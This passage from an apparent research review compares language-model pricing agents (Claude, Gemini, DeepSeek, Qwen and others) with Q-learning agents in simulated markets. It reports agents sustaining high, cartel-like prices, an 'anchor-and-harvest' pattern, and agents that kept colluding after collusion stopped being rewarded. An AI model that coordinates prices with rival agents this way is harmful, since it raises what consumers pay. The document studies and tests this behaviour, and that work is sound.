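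Like the starting values in a Q-table, the opening price comes from outside the market and can affect the outcome long after the first round. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is halfway between the lowest and highest prices the prompt allowed, 0 and 5. An experimenter could change the upper limit, which doesn't affect the most profitable price, and see whether the opening and final prices change with it.

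In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at their opening level of 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.034 a round, less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula, a seller that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. Of the four accounts, the high-price habit fits these runs best. A profit-seeker would have cut its price, and so would a competent collusion-seeker, since a cartel would also have charged less.

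Lee also found that the model that kept prices high did not gain the most. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit index was 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. Across the mixed markets, DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The ranking matches an old theory of price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and loses sales to followers that price just below it. A profit-seeker in Gemini's place would have responded to DeepSeek's lower price more often than Gemini did.

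The ranking may not last, because these were small models and companies replace them every few months. But it does show that agents can reach high prices even with four sellers. In the same market, the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested reached a price index of 0.42, while Claude reached 0.80.

### What the firm shows the model

A firm also decides what information the model receives and what form its answers take. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that these choices can determine whether prices end up high. The study mostly used a harsher market in which products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost.

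In one set-up, the model received a full list of past prices, including its rival's, and chose one price every round. Two such agents could keep prices high even in this market. In another set-up, the model received a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each available price, and software used these probabilities to draw each round's price. The prices of two such agents moved towards the competitive level.

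The researchers reproduced the second kind of agent's behaviour with a simple search rule that keeps most of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that recently earned well, and tries only a few higher prices. No part of the rule involves punishing or inviting a rival.

Language models also did well against some simple rivals. When a scripted rival kept undercutting, the models quickly learned to post a high price that pulled the rival's price up too. In some markets that mixed the two set-ups, one agent held a high price and then briefly dropped it to take sales, a pattern Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. An agent with only a high-price habit would not drop its price, so the profit-seeker account fits better here. Which account fits a language model can therefore depend on how the firm sets it up.

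Whether an agent keeps the same partner can also matter. In an exploratory addition to its main experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* repeated its comparison of permanent and changing partners with untrained language models, using the 7-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers re-paired the agents in the changing group after every round.

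When the prompt left out the rival's price, the Qwen agents charged less with changing partners than with a permanent one in all 16 sets of runs, but the results were inconsistent when the prompt included that price. The smaller model again charged less with changing partners in new runs without the rival's price. Two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, priced high whether or not their partners changed.

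One possible reason for the Qwen result is that a history of rounds with many partners is confusing. If one rival charged a high price and the next a low one, an agent that can't see either price would see its profits change for no apparent reason. The researchers tested part of this idea by showing each agent only its older rounds with its current partner. About half of the effect remained, so mixed histories cannot easily explain all of it.

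The results for Mistral and OLMo are consistent with a habit of pricing high, since their prices stayed high whichever rivals they faced. Qwen charged less when its partners changed, which shows that its behaviour depends on the history in the prompt. This does not establish what it was aiming for, because a profit-seeking agent and one following a simple rule might both lower their prices after a run of disappointing rounds.

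### Weights, prompt and history

A Q-learning agent stores everything it has learned about its rival in its Q-table. A language-model agent's pricing depends on three things. Its weights supply habits, such as Claude's opening price of 2.50. Its prompt can raise or lower prices, even when the wording looks harmless. Its history and notes contain what it has learned about a particular rival.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested language-model agents in a task other than pricing. It found that they kept colluding after collusion stopped being rewarded, and that when one agent was replaced, the remaining one kept behaving as it had before. Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion. If pricing agents work the same way, a firm could end an arrangement by clearing its agent's history, which is much cheaper than retraining a model. But the agent might soon reach high prices again, since the agents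 in studies by Fish and colleagues and by Keppo and colleagues started with blank histories and still reached them.

An experiment could test whether high prices depend on the agents' memory or only on their weights and prompt. Two pairs of agents would first settle at high prices and then exchange partners. Each agent would keep its history and notes in half of the trials and start again without them in the other half. If prices stayed high only when the agents kept their history and notes, the behaviour would depend on memory. If prices became high equally quickly in both conditions, the weights and prompt would be enough to explain it.

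A firm could also train a language model in the market, which would store what the model learned in its weights. The model would then be in much the same position as a Q-learning agent that trained with one partner. Such training produced high prices in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, where the rival copied the model. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, a small Qwen model trained on its own did not reach a collusive outcome within the time available.

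In the baseline duopoly, two patient language models reached a price index of 0.73, about as high as the 0.67 reached by pairs of Q-learning agents. At one price an hour, the language models would settle in about eight days, while a Q-learning agent would need more than a century. However, the runs with the language models ended as soon as prices settled, so they can't show whether the prices would have lasted.

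Other comparisons are not valid. Q-learning agents lost 80% of the price index when they met strangers, and language models lost 56% when one of them was impatient, based on the prices that Keppo and colleagues report. These figures don't show that language models cope better with strangers, because the language models had no earlier arrangement to lose and the researchers had changed what one of them was supposed to maximise. The markets also differ between studies. Lee's results come from a market with four sellers, where the gap between competitive and monopoly profits is larger, and those of Bichler and colleagues come mostly from one with identical products.

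There is also little evidence about how these agents respond to sudden market changes. In the main experiments by Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee, the same sellers faced the same demand throughout. The effect of a new seller would be easier to test with language models than with Q-learning agents, because an experimenter can add a third price to a model's history without changing anything else. The experimenter could then see whether agents that had settled at a high price undercut the newcomer, tried to get it to charge a high price too, or ignored it.
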